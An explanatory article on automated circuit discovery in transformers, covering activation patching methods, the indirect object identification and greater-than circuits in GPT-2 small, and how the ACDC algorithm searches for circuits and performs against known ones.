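# Automated circuit discovery in transformers from activation patching experiments

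## What is a circuit in a transformer?

A circuit is a small set of a transformer's internal connections that is enough to produce one narrow behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Transformers are the kind of neural network behind today's language models. Finding circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs and which of their parts are responsible. In automated circuit discovery, a researcher picks the behaviour and an algorithm searches the model for the circuit. The evidence comes from activation patching, an experiment that replaces one internal signal with its value on a different prompt and measures how much the output changes.

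Researchers found the first circuits in language models by hand, and much of that work used GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) describes it as having 12 layers and 117 million parameters, which is very small by today's standards. Researchers also first tested most of the automated search algorithms on it.

### The parts of the model

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it outputs a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a higher logit means a more probable next token. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If one token's logit exceeds another's by d, the model gives the first token e^d times the probability of the second.

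GPT-2 carries a vector of 768 numbers, called the residual stream, at every token position (*An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*, 2024). The stream starts as the token's embedding, which is the sum of a learned vector for the token and another for its position. Each of the 12 layers has 12 attention heads followed by one MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Every head and MLP takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier components. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own.

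Attention heads are the only components that move information from one position to another. At each position, a head computes three short vectors from the stream: a query and a key, which determine where information comes from, and a value, which determines what information the head moves. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. It "attends" to the positions with large weights. It then takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by another matrix, and adds the result to the stream at the current position.

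### From a sum to a graph

Since the stream is a sum, one can split the input of any component into separate terms. A head in layer 9 (counting from 0) receives the embedding plus the outputs of 108 earlier heads and nine earlier MLPs. The output of a head in layer 3 is one of those terms. It remains in the sum because the layers in between can only add to the stream, and anything they add that cancels it is a separate term. So it makes sense to draw a direct edge from the layer 3 head to the layer 9 head. Elhage and colleagues give such a connection "virtual weights", the product of the matrix through which the earlier component writes and the matrix through which the later one reads. Layer normalisation rescales the stream before each component reads it, and the scale depends on all the terms together, so the split into separate contributions is exact only before that step.

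These long connections seem to matter in practice. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tests all 28,512 possible connections between heads in GPT-2 and finds 1,051 statistically significant. These span a median of five layers, compared with four for all possible connections. A graph that joined only neighbouring layers would miss most of the significant connections.

The computation graph of GPT-2 small has as its nodes the embedding, 144 heads, 12 MLPs and the final logits, with an edge from each node to every node that comes after it. Researchers usually count a head's query, key and value as separate inputs; Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, accordingly write an edge as a sender, a receiver and the particular input of the receiver that the sender feeds. Twelve layers form 66 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, and 78 if one also pairs each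 layer with itself, as one must for heads that feed the MLP of their own layer. The rest is multiplication:

| Edge | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Head to a later head's query, key or value | 66 × 12 × 12 × 3 | 28,512 |
| MLP to a later head's query, key or value | 66 × 12 × 3 | 2,376 |
| Embedding to a head's query, key or value | 144 × 3 | 432 |
| Head to an MLP in the same or a later layer | 78 × 12 | 936 |
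| Embedding or MLP to a later MLP | 12 + 66 | 78 |
| Any of these nodes to the logits | 1 + 144 + 12 | 157 |
| Total | | 32,491 |

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses this figure. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the ACDC search algorithm, gives 32,923 instead. The difference is 432, or three per head, which is the number you would add by also counting the links from each head's query, key and value to its output.

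The number of edges depends heavily on the chosen level of detail. If each head has a single input, the same arithmetic gives 11,611 edges. A finer graph can have a node for each neuron inside the MLPs, or a separate node for every component at each token position. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) counts about 593,000 edges in the graph with positions for one sentence-completion task in GPT-2 small, and 25.7 million in the larger Llama-3-8B. The extra detail can be useful. Conmy and colleagues note that in a small model that completes Python documentation, one head does two different jobs at two different positions, which a graph without positions cannot separate.

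### Behaviours, prompts and circuits

A circuit is always defined for a particular behaviour, which researchers specify with a set of prompts and a metric. They pair each clean prompt, which elicits the behaviour, with a corrupted prompt that is as similar as possible but does not elicit it. For subject-verb agreement, an example from Hanna and colleagues, the clean prompt might be "The keys on the cabinet" and the corrupted one "The key on the cabinet". The metric could be the probability of "are" minus that of "is".

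The choice of corrupted prompt helps define the behaviour being studied. Both of these prompts call for a verb, so the components that predict a verb behave alike on both and will not show up in the circuit, which will include only the components that handle grammatical number.

Hanna and colleagues define a circuit as the minimal subgraph, running from inputs to logits, whose behaviour on the task is faithful to that of the whole model. To check this one has to run the circuit by itself, and the additive stream provides a way. Let zᵤ be the output of node u in the current run and z′ᵤ its output on the corrupted prompt. Set iₑ to 1 if the edge e from u to v is in the circuit and to 0 if it is not. Then node v receives

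Σ [ iₑ · zᵤ + (1 − iₑ) · z′ᵤ ]

summed over all the edges that lead into it. With every iₑ at 1 this is the ordinary model on the clean prompt, and with every iₑ at 0 it is the model on the corrupted one. A good circuit sets very few of them to 1 and still gives nearly the clean answer.

Researchers can aim for a minimal circuit, but they can't check every candidate because there are 2^32,491 ways to choose a subset of the edges. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) use a looser definition that is probably closer to what people do in practice. They define a circuit as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance. Under this definition, the result depends on how one draws the graph, selects the edges and measures success.

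### The circuit for indirect object identification

The best-known circuit in a language model is the one Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found by hand in GPT-2 small, in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of 100,000 such prompts, and the right name's logit exceeded the wrong name's by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

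For comparison prompts, they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name occurs twice and no single answer stands out. Averaging over ordinary IOI prompts would have worked poorly, because every such prompt repeats a name and the average would have preserved that information. The later paper by Hanna and colleagues corrupts IOI prompts more lightly, changing only the second "John" to a third name.

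Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the logits, but it is easier to follow forwards. Roughly, the circuit finds the name that occurs twice, rules it out and copies the other name. Each head's label gives its layer first, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

The first stage takes place at the second "John". Duplicate token heads (0.1 and 3.0, and less cleanly 0.10) attend from there to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. A second route reaches the same result in two steps. Previous token heads (2.2 and 4.11) copy information about the first "John" onto the next word, "went". Induction heads (5.5 and 6.9, with 5.8 and 5.9 as weaker versions) then use that information at the second "John" to attend to "went". Induction heads were already known from other work to continue repeated sequences, but here their output indicates the position of the first "John".

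Next come the S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10), named for the subject, S, of the second clause. They act at the final word, "to", where the model has to make its prediction. They attend to the second "John", pick up the message that this name is a repeat, and pass it into the queries of the heads that follow, which then attend less to "John". The message has two parts: which name to avoid, and which position to avoid. By feeding these heads altered versions of each, Wang and colleagues could fit a simple formula:

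logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

P is 1 when the position information is correct and −1 when it points to the wrong name. T is 1 for the correct name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the wrong one. In the formula, position counts for more than twice as much as the name. When both are reversed, the logit for "John" exceeds the logit for "Mary" by about as much as "Mary" normally exceeds "John". The formula's average error is 7% of the normal logit difference.

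The name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0), which also act at "to", supply the answer. With "John" suppressed, they attend mostly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and raise the logit of the name they attend to. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers passed the residual stream at a name's position directly through each head's value and output matrices and on to the logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

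Two other groups of heads fit this account less well. Negative name mover heads (10.7 and 11.10) lower the logit of the name they attend to, the reverse of what name movers do. The researchers speculate that this makes the model's predictions less confident, which avoids large losses when they are wrong. Eight backup name mover heads contribute little in normal runs but take over when the researchers disable the three regular name movers, so disabling those three lowers the logit difference by only 5%. This compensation is a problem for any method that tests components one at a time.

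The circuit has 26 heads. It keeps 87% of the model's logit difference when every other head is held at its average value over the comparison prompts. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, as the circuit suggests, repeating both names should confuse it. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt made the model prefer the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. Mentioning "John" again instead did not increase the errors. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit.

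The explanation still has large gaps. The circuit covers only attention heads and leaves the MLPs unchanged. Disabling any single MLP other than the first does little damage, but disabling all the later ones together destroys the behaviour. The paper does not explain what these later MLPs contribute.

MLPs have the main role in a second circuit found by hand. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) used prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should exceed 32. They corrupted these prompts by changing the start year's last two digits to 01. Attention heads in the middle layers bring the start year to the final position, and MLPs 8 to 11 raise the probability of later years. Together, these heads and MLPs keep 89.5% of the model's performance.

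### From case studies to test cases

These two circuits became the reference for evaluating automated methods. To use them that way, Conmy and colleagues had to turn each into a list of edges, 1,041 for IOI and 262 for greater-than, which took some guesswork. For IOI, they connected every head in one group to every head in the next, whether or not anyone had tested the connection. For greater-than, they left out most of the early connections into the heads' queries, which would have made up more than half of the circuit, and included the early MLPs as a compromise. Their IOI edge list reaches a logit difference of 3.24 on their prompts, compared with 4.11 for the full model. An algorithm that disagrees with the reference may be right, since the reference, as they acknowledge, probably contains superfluous edges and misses important ones.

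Researchers still use the greater-than and IOI circuits because no others are better understood. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* tests a newer method, which describes a model in terms of learned features, on greater-than because its circuit is well characterised. IOI is now so well known that an AI agent that "discovers" its circuit may just be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5, when asked, describes the circuit with its name movers and S-inhibition heads, though it credits the work to Anthropic when most of the researchers were at Redwood Research.

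Finding the IOI circuit by hand was slow. For each group of heads, the researchers patched the candidates one at a time, averaging over more than 200 pairs of prompts. They then studied the attention patterns of the heads that stood out and designed separate experiments to test what each group did, before moving one step back in the circuit and repeating the process. They skipped some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time. The resulting account covers one sentence type in one small model and leaves out the model's MLPs.

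Haklay and colleagues object that manual discovery is also prone to human bias, and that researchers often infer a connection between two heads because one attends strongly to the other's position, which may be weak evidence of a causal link. An algorithm can at least apply the same test to every edge.

Conmy and colleagues observed that the manual studies followed a common routine. Researchers choose a behaviour, along with prompts and a measure for it, then choose the level of detail, and then patch repeatedly to remove the parts the behaviour does not depend on. The first two steps require judgement, as does working out afterwards what the remaining parts do. Conmy and colleagues set out to automate the patching because it is repetitive and has a clear criterion.

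## What does one patching experiment measure?

An activation patching experiment compares three runs of the same model. The runs for the IOI sentence are described below. In each, the logit difference is Mary's logit minus John's.

1. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and saves the activations of the components under study.
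2. In the corrupted run, the model gets "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", for which the right answer is "John". The researcher records the logit difference.
3. In the patched run, the model gets the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the output of one component, say an attention head, with its saved clean value. Everything after that point responds to the change as usual.

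*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the procedure in these three steps. Comparing components requires repeating only the third run for each one, so testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes 146 runs per pair of prompts. The two prompts need the same number of tokens so that their positions line up. For this reason, *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) limits its patching to corruptions that replace or misspell words and leaves out those that change the token count.

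Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one, and that restoring one head brings it from −4 to −1. The patch effect is −1 − (−4) = 3. Since the two unpatched runs are 8 apart, one can also express the effect as a fraction of that distance:

normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = 3/8

A value of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it completely restored the clean logit difference. Values below 0 occur when a head pushes the model away from the right answer. In the example, the model still gives "John" the higher probability after the patch, but the odds are about 3 to 1 instead of 55 to 1. The formula is widely used. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) applies it to a model that predicts numbers from tables, with the predicted number in place of the logit difference.

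### Noising and denoising

The patch above puts a clean activation into a corrupted run, which is denoising. Noising is the reverse, replacing the head's activation in a clean run with its value from the corrupted run. Suppose this lowers the logit difference from 4 to 2. The same head then has an effect of 3 under denoising and 2 under noising, and both measurements are correct.

Write a for the clean prompt, a′ for the corrupted one and M for the component. Let Y(a, M(a′)) be the logit difference when the model runs on a but M takes the value it has on a′. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, define the two effects as

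natural indirect effect (noising) = Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) = 4 − 2 = 2

pure indirect effect (denoising) = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′, M(a′)) = −1 − (−4) = 3

The vocabulary comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches in some patients. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The indirect effect is the change in recovery if patients went without the drug but took as much aspirin as they would have with it. Doctors can rarely measure this, because they would have to observe the same patient both treated and untreated.

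A neural network can be run again under changed conditions, as Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They applied the method to gender bias in language models, treating neurons and attention heads as the mediators. After "The nurse said that", their model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. To find a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it has when the prompt contains "man". A small share of the components accounted for much of the effect.

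The names "pure" and "natural" are confusing if you know them from statistics, where they are synonyms. According to *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015), Robins and Greenland defined "pure" effects in 1992 and Pearl relabelled them "natural". Vaidyanathan and colleagues' pure indirect effect is Pearl's natural indirect effect, and they keep both names only to distinguish the two directions of patching.

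Pearl also proved an identity that helps explain why the directions differ. The total effect of a change equals its indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. In the example, 8 = 3 − (−5). The patched run, at −1, is 3 above the corrupted run and 5 below the clean one. It is both a corrupted run with one head restored and a clean run with everything except that head's contribution corrupted. Denoising a head therefore amounts to noising the rest of the model, which is a very different experiment from noising the head.

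Suppose two components, A and B, each have the value 1 in a clean run and 0 in a corrupted run.

| Output | Noising A alone | Denoising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 → 0, effect 1 | 0 → 0, effect 0 |
| A OR B | 1 → 1, effect 0 | 0 → 1, effect 1 |
| A + B | 2 → 1, effect 1 | 0 → 1, effect 1 |

Suppose an output depends on two components, A and B. If it needs both (an AND gate), corrupting A (noising) destroys the output, but restoring A (denoising) achieves nothing while B is still corrupted. If either one is enough (an OR gate), restoring A brings the output back, but corrupting A does no harm while B is intact. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use these two cases to argue that noising shows which activations are necessary to maintain a behaviour and denoising shows which are sufficient to restore it. They expect AND gates where one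 head depends on another in series, and OR gates where heads are redundant. The backup name movers in the IOI circuit are an example of OR, so noising understates the importance of the regular name movers.

Denoising also favours late components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Noising finds the head, the neuron and both embeddings. Denoising finds only the neuron, whose clean activation already contains the result of the earlier steps. So a large denoising effect may show where the answer arrives after other components have computed it.

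Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, proved that for gates wired straight to the output, noising recovers all the inputs of an AND or a sum, and denoising recovers all the inputs of an OR or a sum. They then searched for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small in both directions. They labelled an edge AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising did, and additive if both did. To check the labels, they removed one or two edges into the same node. Removing a second edge added little to the effect for AND edges and a lot for additive ones, as expected. Removing a single OR edge had little effect, but the way they picked those edges almost guarantees that result. The labels are also reliable only if the two searches return about the same number of edges. Chen and colleagues point out that most discovery algorithms use noising alone.

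### Nodes, edges and paths

Patching a head's output changes the input to every later component that uses it. The measured effect therefore combines the head's direct effect on the logits with its effects through other heads and MLPs. Patching edges instead of nodes can separate these effects. In the sums from the previous section, patching node u replaces zᵤ with z′ᵤ in the input of every later node, while patching the edge from u to v replaces it only in the input of v.

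Wang and colleagues introduced a version of this, called path patching, for their work on IOI. It takes four runs. In the first two, they save all activations on the corrupted and the clean prompt. In the third, they use the clean prompt but set the sending head to its corrupted value and keep every other head at its clean value, which blocks any route through those heads. They save what now reaches the receiver, for example the query of a name mover head. In the fourth, they use the clean prompt again, replace only that query and let everything after it respond normally. They then measure the logit difference.

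In path patching with the logits as the receiver, the heads that stood out were the name movers and negative name movers in the last layers. The S-inhibition heads appeared only when the receiver was the name movers' queries. Patching whole nodes could not have revealed this route because, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain, it gives the same result whether component A acts on the output through component B, or acts on it directly while B reads A's signal and amplifies it.

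Whether a route counts as direct depends on which components are nodes in the graph. Wang and colleagues recomputed the MLPs' outputs in the third run, so they counted a route from a head through an MLP to the receiver as direct. The same route is mediated in a graph where MLPs are nodes, such as the one Conmy and colleagues search.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to whole routes from input to output. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a running sum. Its output is f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x. Now give each occurrence of x its own label:

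f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Each of the four routes has its own copy of the input. To test whether f₁ uses what f₀ computes, we set x₃ to the corrupted input and leave the others clean. Patching f₀ as a node would also change x₁, and patching f₁ would also change x₂. Changing x₃ alone measures a version of what Pearl called a path-specific effect. The number of routes doubles with each added layer, so in a deep model we can only test routes in groups.

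Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used such groups to test explanations by corrupting every route that an explanation leaves out and measuring how much the model's loss changed. In a two-layer model without MLPs, they tested the usual account of induction heads, in which the output of a previous-token head determines where the induction head attends. On a scale where 0% means an account does no better than assuming that the induction heads do nothing, this one scored 28%. It had identified the right heads but missed many of the connections between them. Adding routes that carry the relevant tokens through the other first-layer heads raised the score to 49%.

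### What replaces the activation

To remove a component's contribution, a researcher has to replace its activation with another value. Zero is the simplest choice, but later components may rely on the activation's average value as a constant, and Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results. Replacing the activation with its mean keeps such constants and removes only what varies between prompts. The mean depends on which prompts are averaged, so Wang and colleagues averaged within each sentence template, where a given position always had the same grammatical role.

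Many researchers now prefer to replace an activation with its value from another prompt. Conmy and colleagues do too, citing an argument that zeros and means both push the model too far from activations it could produce. But on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, their search did poorly with values from other prompts and recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros.

A fourth option is Gaussian noise, which Meng and colleagues used in 2022 to study how models recall facts. They corrupted the run by adding random noise to the embeddings of the key words, then patched in clean activations. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with swapping the key words for similar ones. On 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", they patched a window of several neighbouring MLPs in GPT-2 XL at a time. The effects peaked clearly around layer 16 with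 noise, but this peak almost disappeared with swapped words and was two to five times lower across window sizes.

The researchers suspected that noise disrupts the model in ways unrelated to the missing information, and looked for signs of this in the IOI circuit. With noise on the second "John", the name movers split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21, instead of attending mostly to "Mary". Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference after a word swap but only half of it after noise. One duplicate token head seemed to harm performance under noise. They call this evidence tentative. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, the word swap gave the sharper peak. The researchers recommend swapping words, and using noise only when no matching word exists.

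Patching methods still vary. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying the models that score answers during training, uses noising by default and warns that replacing activations with zeros takes the model outside its normal range. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) inserts a head's mean activation over many clean prompts into a corrupted run and measures the change in the right answer's probability.

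### How to score the change

The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of patch. To simplify the invented denoising experiment from earlier, we can assume that "Mary" and "John" are the only possible answers. The KL divergence, Σ P ln(P/Q), measures how far a distribution Q over answers is from the clean run's distribution P.

| Measure | Corrupted | Patched | Clean | Normalised effect |
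|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −4 | −1 | 4 | 0.38 |
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.018 | 0.269 | 0.982 | 0.26 |
| KL divergence from clean run | 3.86 | 1.21 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Is "Mary" the top answer? | no | no | yes | 0 |

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference as a metric. It is close to a linear function of the residual stream, so a head that adds 3 to it tends to add 3 whatever the other heads do. The effect of that increase on probability depends on the starting point. Raising the logit difference from −4 to −1 adds 25 percentage points, while raising it from −1 to 2 adds 61. Accuracy is a worse metric than probability, since it attributes the whole improvement to whichever component pushes the right answer into first place.

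Another weakness of probability as a metric is that it can miss the negative name movers, as Zhang and Nanda found. The corruption had already lowered the right answer's probability to 0.03, so it could hardly fall further, and head 11.10 stayed below their detection threshold. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability was 0.0005 and they detected neither negative head. With the logit difference, they detected both heads in both cases.

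The logit difference can also mislead. In the corrupted run, the model strongly favors the wrong answer, so a patch that damages the model and flattens its output will look helpful. In the example, such a patch would move the logit difference from −4 to 0, an effect of 4, which is larger than the effect of the head that carries the information. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest checking the two logits separately. The KL divergence compares the full output with that of the clean run and counts any departure, in either direction, as an error. This makes it a reasonable choice for circuit discovery, but it also includes changes unrelated to the task.

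### The corrupted prompt decides the question

The same heads can have a large or a small effect depending on the corrupted prompt. The experiment behind Wang and colleagues' formula for the S-inhibition heads is a striking case. They ran ordinary IOI prompts, where the logit difference averaged 3.55 in this experiment, and replaced the outputs of these heads with their outputs on altered prompts. For the sentence about Mary and John, two of the alterations would look like this:

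- "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Peter gave an apple to" has new names in the same pattern. The logit difference fell to 2.45, an effect of 1.10.
- "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave an apple to" has the first two names in reverse order. The logit difference fell to −0.99, an effect of 4.54.

Both patches use the same heads and clean prompts. The first removes the information from the heads about which name to avoid, and the second reverses their information about that name's position. The first patch alone would make these heads look fairly unimportant. The correct answer to the second altered sentence is still "Mary", so the clean and altered runs should give nearly the same logit difference, and normalising the effect would mean dividing by almost zero.

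The choice of corruption also affects which heads patching detects. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", they detected only one of the three name movers. When they changed the first two names instead, they detected all three with almost every combination of method and measure.

In tasks other than IOI, too, what patching locates depends on how the two prompts differ. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark, and patching from an Italian translation locates those that store the language. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) applies two corruptions to multiple-choice questions, one that changes the symbol of the correct option and one that changes its content. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes that isolate one property for exploration,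 and varying everything the circuit is supposed to handle when confirming a finished circuit.

### What a single effect is evidence for

A large noising effect is good evidence that, on these prompts and with the rest of the model intact, the output depends on information that differs between the two prompts and passes through the patched component. It does not show what the component does with that information. An effect near zero is weaker evidence that the component doesn't matter, since another component may compensate for it or, in denoising, it may have an effect only together with another component that is still corrupted. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that a small average error over many prompts is compatible with large errors on a few, where the model may be using a different mechanism.

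The effects of different components need not add up to one, so an effect of 3/8 does not mean that a component accounts for 3/8 of the behaviour. When Zhang and Nanda patched groups of neighbouring MLPs together, the peak effect was typically at least 20% larger than the sum of the individual effects.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends interpreting each result locally and checking whether patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, the proposed circuit preserves it when run alone, and all of this holds on new prompts. More prompts will not solve a problem described in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024), which is that causal effects in neural networks are generally not transitive. Even if patching A changes B and patching B changes the output, patching A may leave the output unchanged. An algorithm that tests edges one at a time can therefore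 assemble a chain in which every edge has a real effect but the first component does not affect the output.

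## How does ACDC find a circuit by patching?

Conmy and colleagues drew a three-step routine from the manual studies. A researcher chooses a behaviour, then a level of detail, and then patches repeatedly. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) automates only the patching. The user supplies the graph, the clean and corrupted prompts, and a threshold τ (tau) that controls how many edges ACDC keeps.

### The algorithm

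ACDC starts with the whole graph and removes edges from it. H is the graph that remains at any point. When H runs on the clean prompt, every removed edge carries its value from the corrupted prompt. The error D(H), which starts at 0, is the KL divergence between the full model's next-token probabilities and those of H, averaged over the prompts.

1. Sort the nodes in reverse topological order, so that each node comes before all the nodes that feed it. The logits come first and the embedding last.
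2. Take the next node, v, and one of the edges into it, from w to v. Remove the edge temporarily, run the model, and calculate the rise in error, D(H without w → v) − D(H).
3. If the rise is less than τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise put it back.
4. Repeat for the other edges into v, then move on to the next node until none remain.

If a node has lost all its outgoing edges, its inputs can no longer affect the logits. ACDC therefore removes its incoming edges too, so the search effectively continues only through the nodes it has kept.

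ACDC measures the effect of each removal relative to the current subgraph rather than the full model, so small errors can accumulate. After n removals, the total error can be up to n times τ.

Take an invented model in which three early heads, A, B and C, read the input and feed a later head, D, which feeds the output. A and B do the same job. Removing either A → D or B → D alone gives an error of 0.01, but removing both gives 0.5. C contributes a little, and removing C → D adds 0.02. With τ = 0.05, the search goes like this:

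| Edge tested | Error before | Error after | Rise | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D → output | 0 | 0.52 | 0.52 | keep |
| C → D | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | remove |
| B → D | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | remove |
| A → D | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.49 | keep |
| input → C | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 | remove |
| input → B | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 | remove |
| input → A | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.49 | keep |

The circuit is input → A → D → output, with an error of 0.03. If ACDC had tested A → D before B → D, it would have removed A and kept B. The two circuits are equally good, and neither shows that the model has a backup.

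The threshold matters as much as the order. At τ = 0.005 every edge in the example survives. At τ = 0.5 the search keeps D → output but then removes all three edges into D, because removing them raises the error by 0.02, 0.01 and 0.49, each below the threshold. The final error is 0.52, and the one surviving edge carries only corrupted values. Conmy and colleagues remove such edges from their IOI circuit by deleting any edge not on a path from the input.

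### The order of visiting

Conmy and colleagues built a real version of the redundant pair. In a one-layer transformer with two heads, x and y, the MLP computes

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This is an OR gate, and both heads start at 1. ACDC removed the first input it tested and kept the second.

Chen and colleagues prove that the smallest faithful circuit needs only one edge from each OR gate, so keeping only one is correct by that standard. But the result can mislead someone who reads it as a full list of the parts involved, or who compares two circuits that differ only in which backup was kept. The 2026 paper *Navigating by Old Maps* describes a denoising version of ACDC that starts from the corrupted run and tests each edge by restoring its clean value. That version should keep both heads, but it may miss some inputs of an AND gate.

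In most of their experiments, Conmy and colleagues tested edges from later layers first and, within a layer, from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones. On one task, they got better results by reversing the order of the heads. The numbering of heads within a layer has no meaning, so this suggests that the search can depend on an arbitrary choice.

### Tests on five known circuits

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on five behaviours with known circuits to see whether it recovers the right edges. The first two were IOI and greater-than. The third was predicting the next argument name in a Python function's documentation, done by a four-layer model without MLPs. The last two came from tiny transformers produced by tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into a transformer's weights. One calculates the proportion of x's so far in a list, and the other reverses a list. Their circuits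 have 10 and 15 edges respectively and, unlike the other three, are known by construction.

They compared ACDC with two older methods that they adapted for the purpose. Subnetwork probing learns a mask that selects components. The head importance score for pruning (HISP), which Michel, Levy and Neubig proposed in 2019, ranks components by a gradient. In the adapted version, the importance of a component C is

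I = average over prompts of | (C(x) − C(x′)) · ∂F/∂C(x) |

Here C(x) and C(x′) are the component's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and F is the measure of performance. The gradient indicates how much F would respond to a small change in C, and the difference between the outputs is the actual change. HISP keeps the k components with the highest scores. It is fast, but it found neither input of the OR gate above because the ReLU's gradient is zero when both heads are at 1.

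Each method has a setting that makes its circuit larger or smaller. At each setting, the researchers measured the share of the reference circuit's edges that the method found and the share of all other edges that it wrongly included. Plotting the first against the second gives a ROC curve, and the area under it (AUC) is 1 for a method that separates the two kinds of edge perfectly. They joined the points in the least favourable way, so an area below 0.5 does not necessarily mean the method did worse than guessing.

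| Behaviour | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | HISP | ACDC, task measure | ACDC, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Greater-than | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Python documentation | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Tracr, proportion | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.68 | same as first column | 1.00 |
| Tracr, reverse | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.58 | same as first column | 1.00 |

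The first three columns use corrupted activations and the KL divergence, except for the tracr models, whose numerical outputs require a squared distance. The fourth column replaces the KL divergence with the measure from the original manual study, such as the logit difference for IOI. The last column replaces removed edges with zeros.

With the default settings, ACDC comes first on all three language tasks. Scoring by edges is slightly unfair to the other two methods, which select nodes and have to accept every edge between them, but ACDC also leads on these tasks when scored by nodes. Because of the tracr models, its average over all five behaviours is only 0.72, against 0.71 for HISP. The paper's text lists tracr-reverse among ACDC's wins, but HISP is well ahead on that task in the paper's table of results with corrupted activations.

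### What ACDC found in GPT-2 small

The paper's best-known result is from the greater-than task, where ACDC selected 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. These edges included all five types of component in the manual circuit. All 68 were among the edges found by hand, but the manual circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC recovered only about a quarter of them. The run measured the difference in probability between right and wrong years, and the AUC for that measure is only 0.46. A well-chosen threshold can give a circuit with no false positives even when the method does badly across the full range of thresholds, and a new task would have no reference circuit to help choose it.

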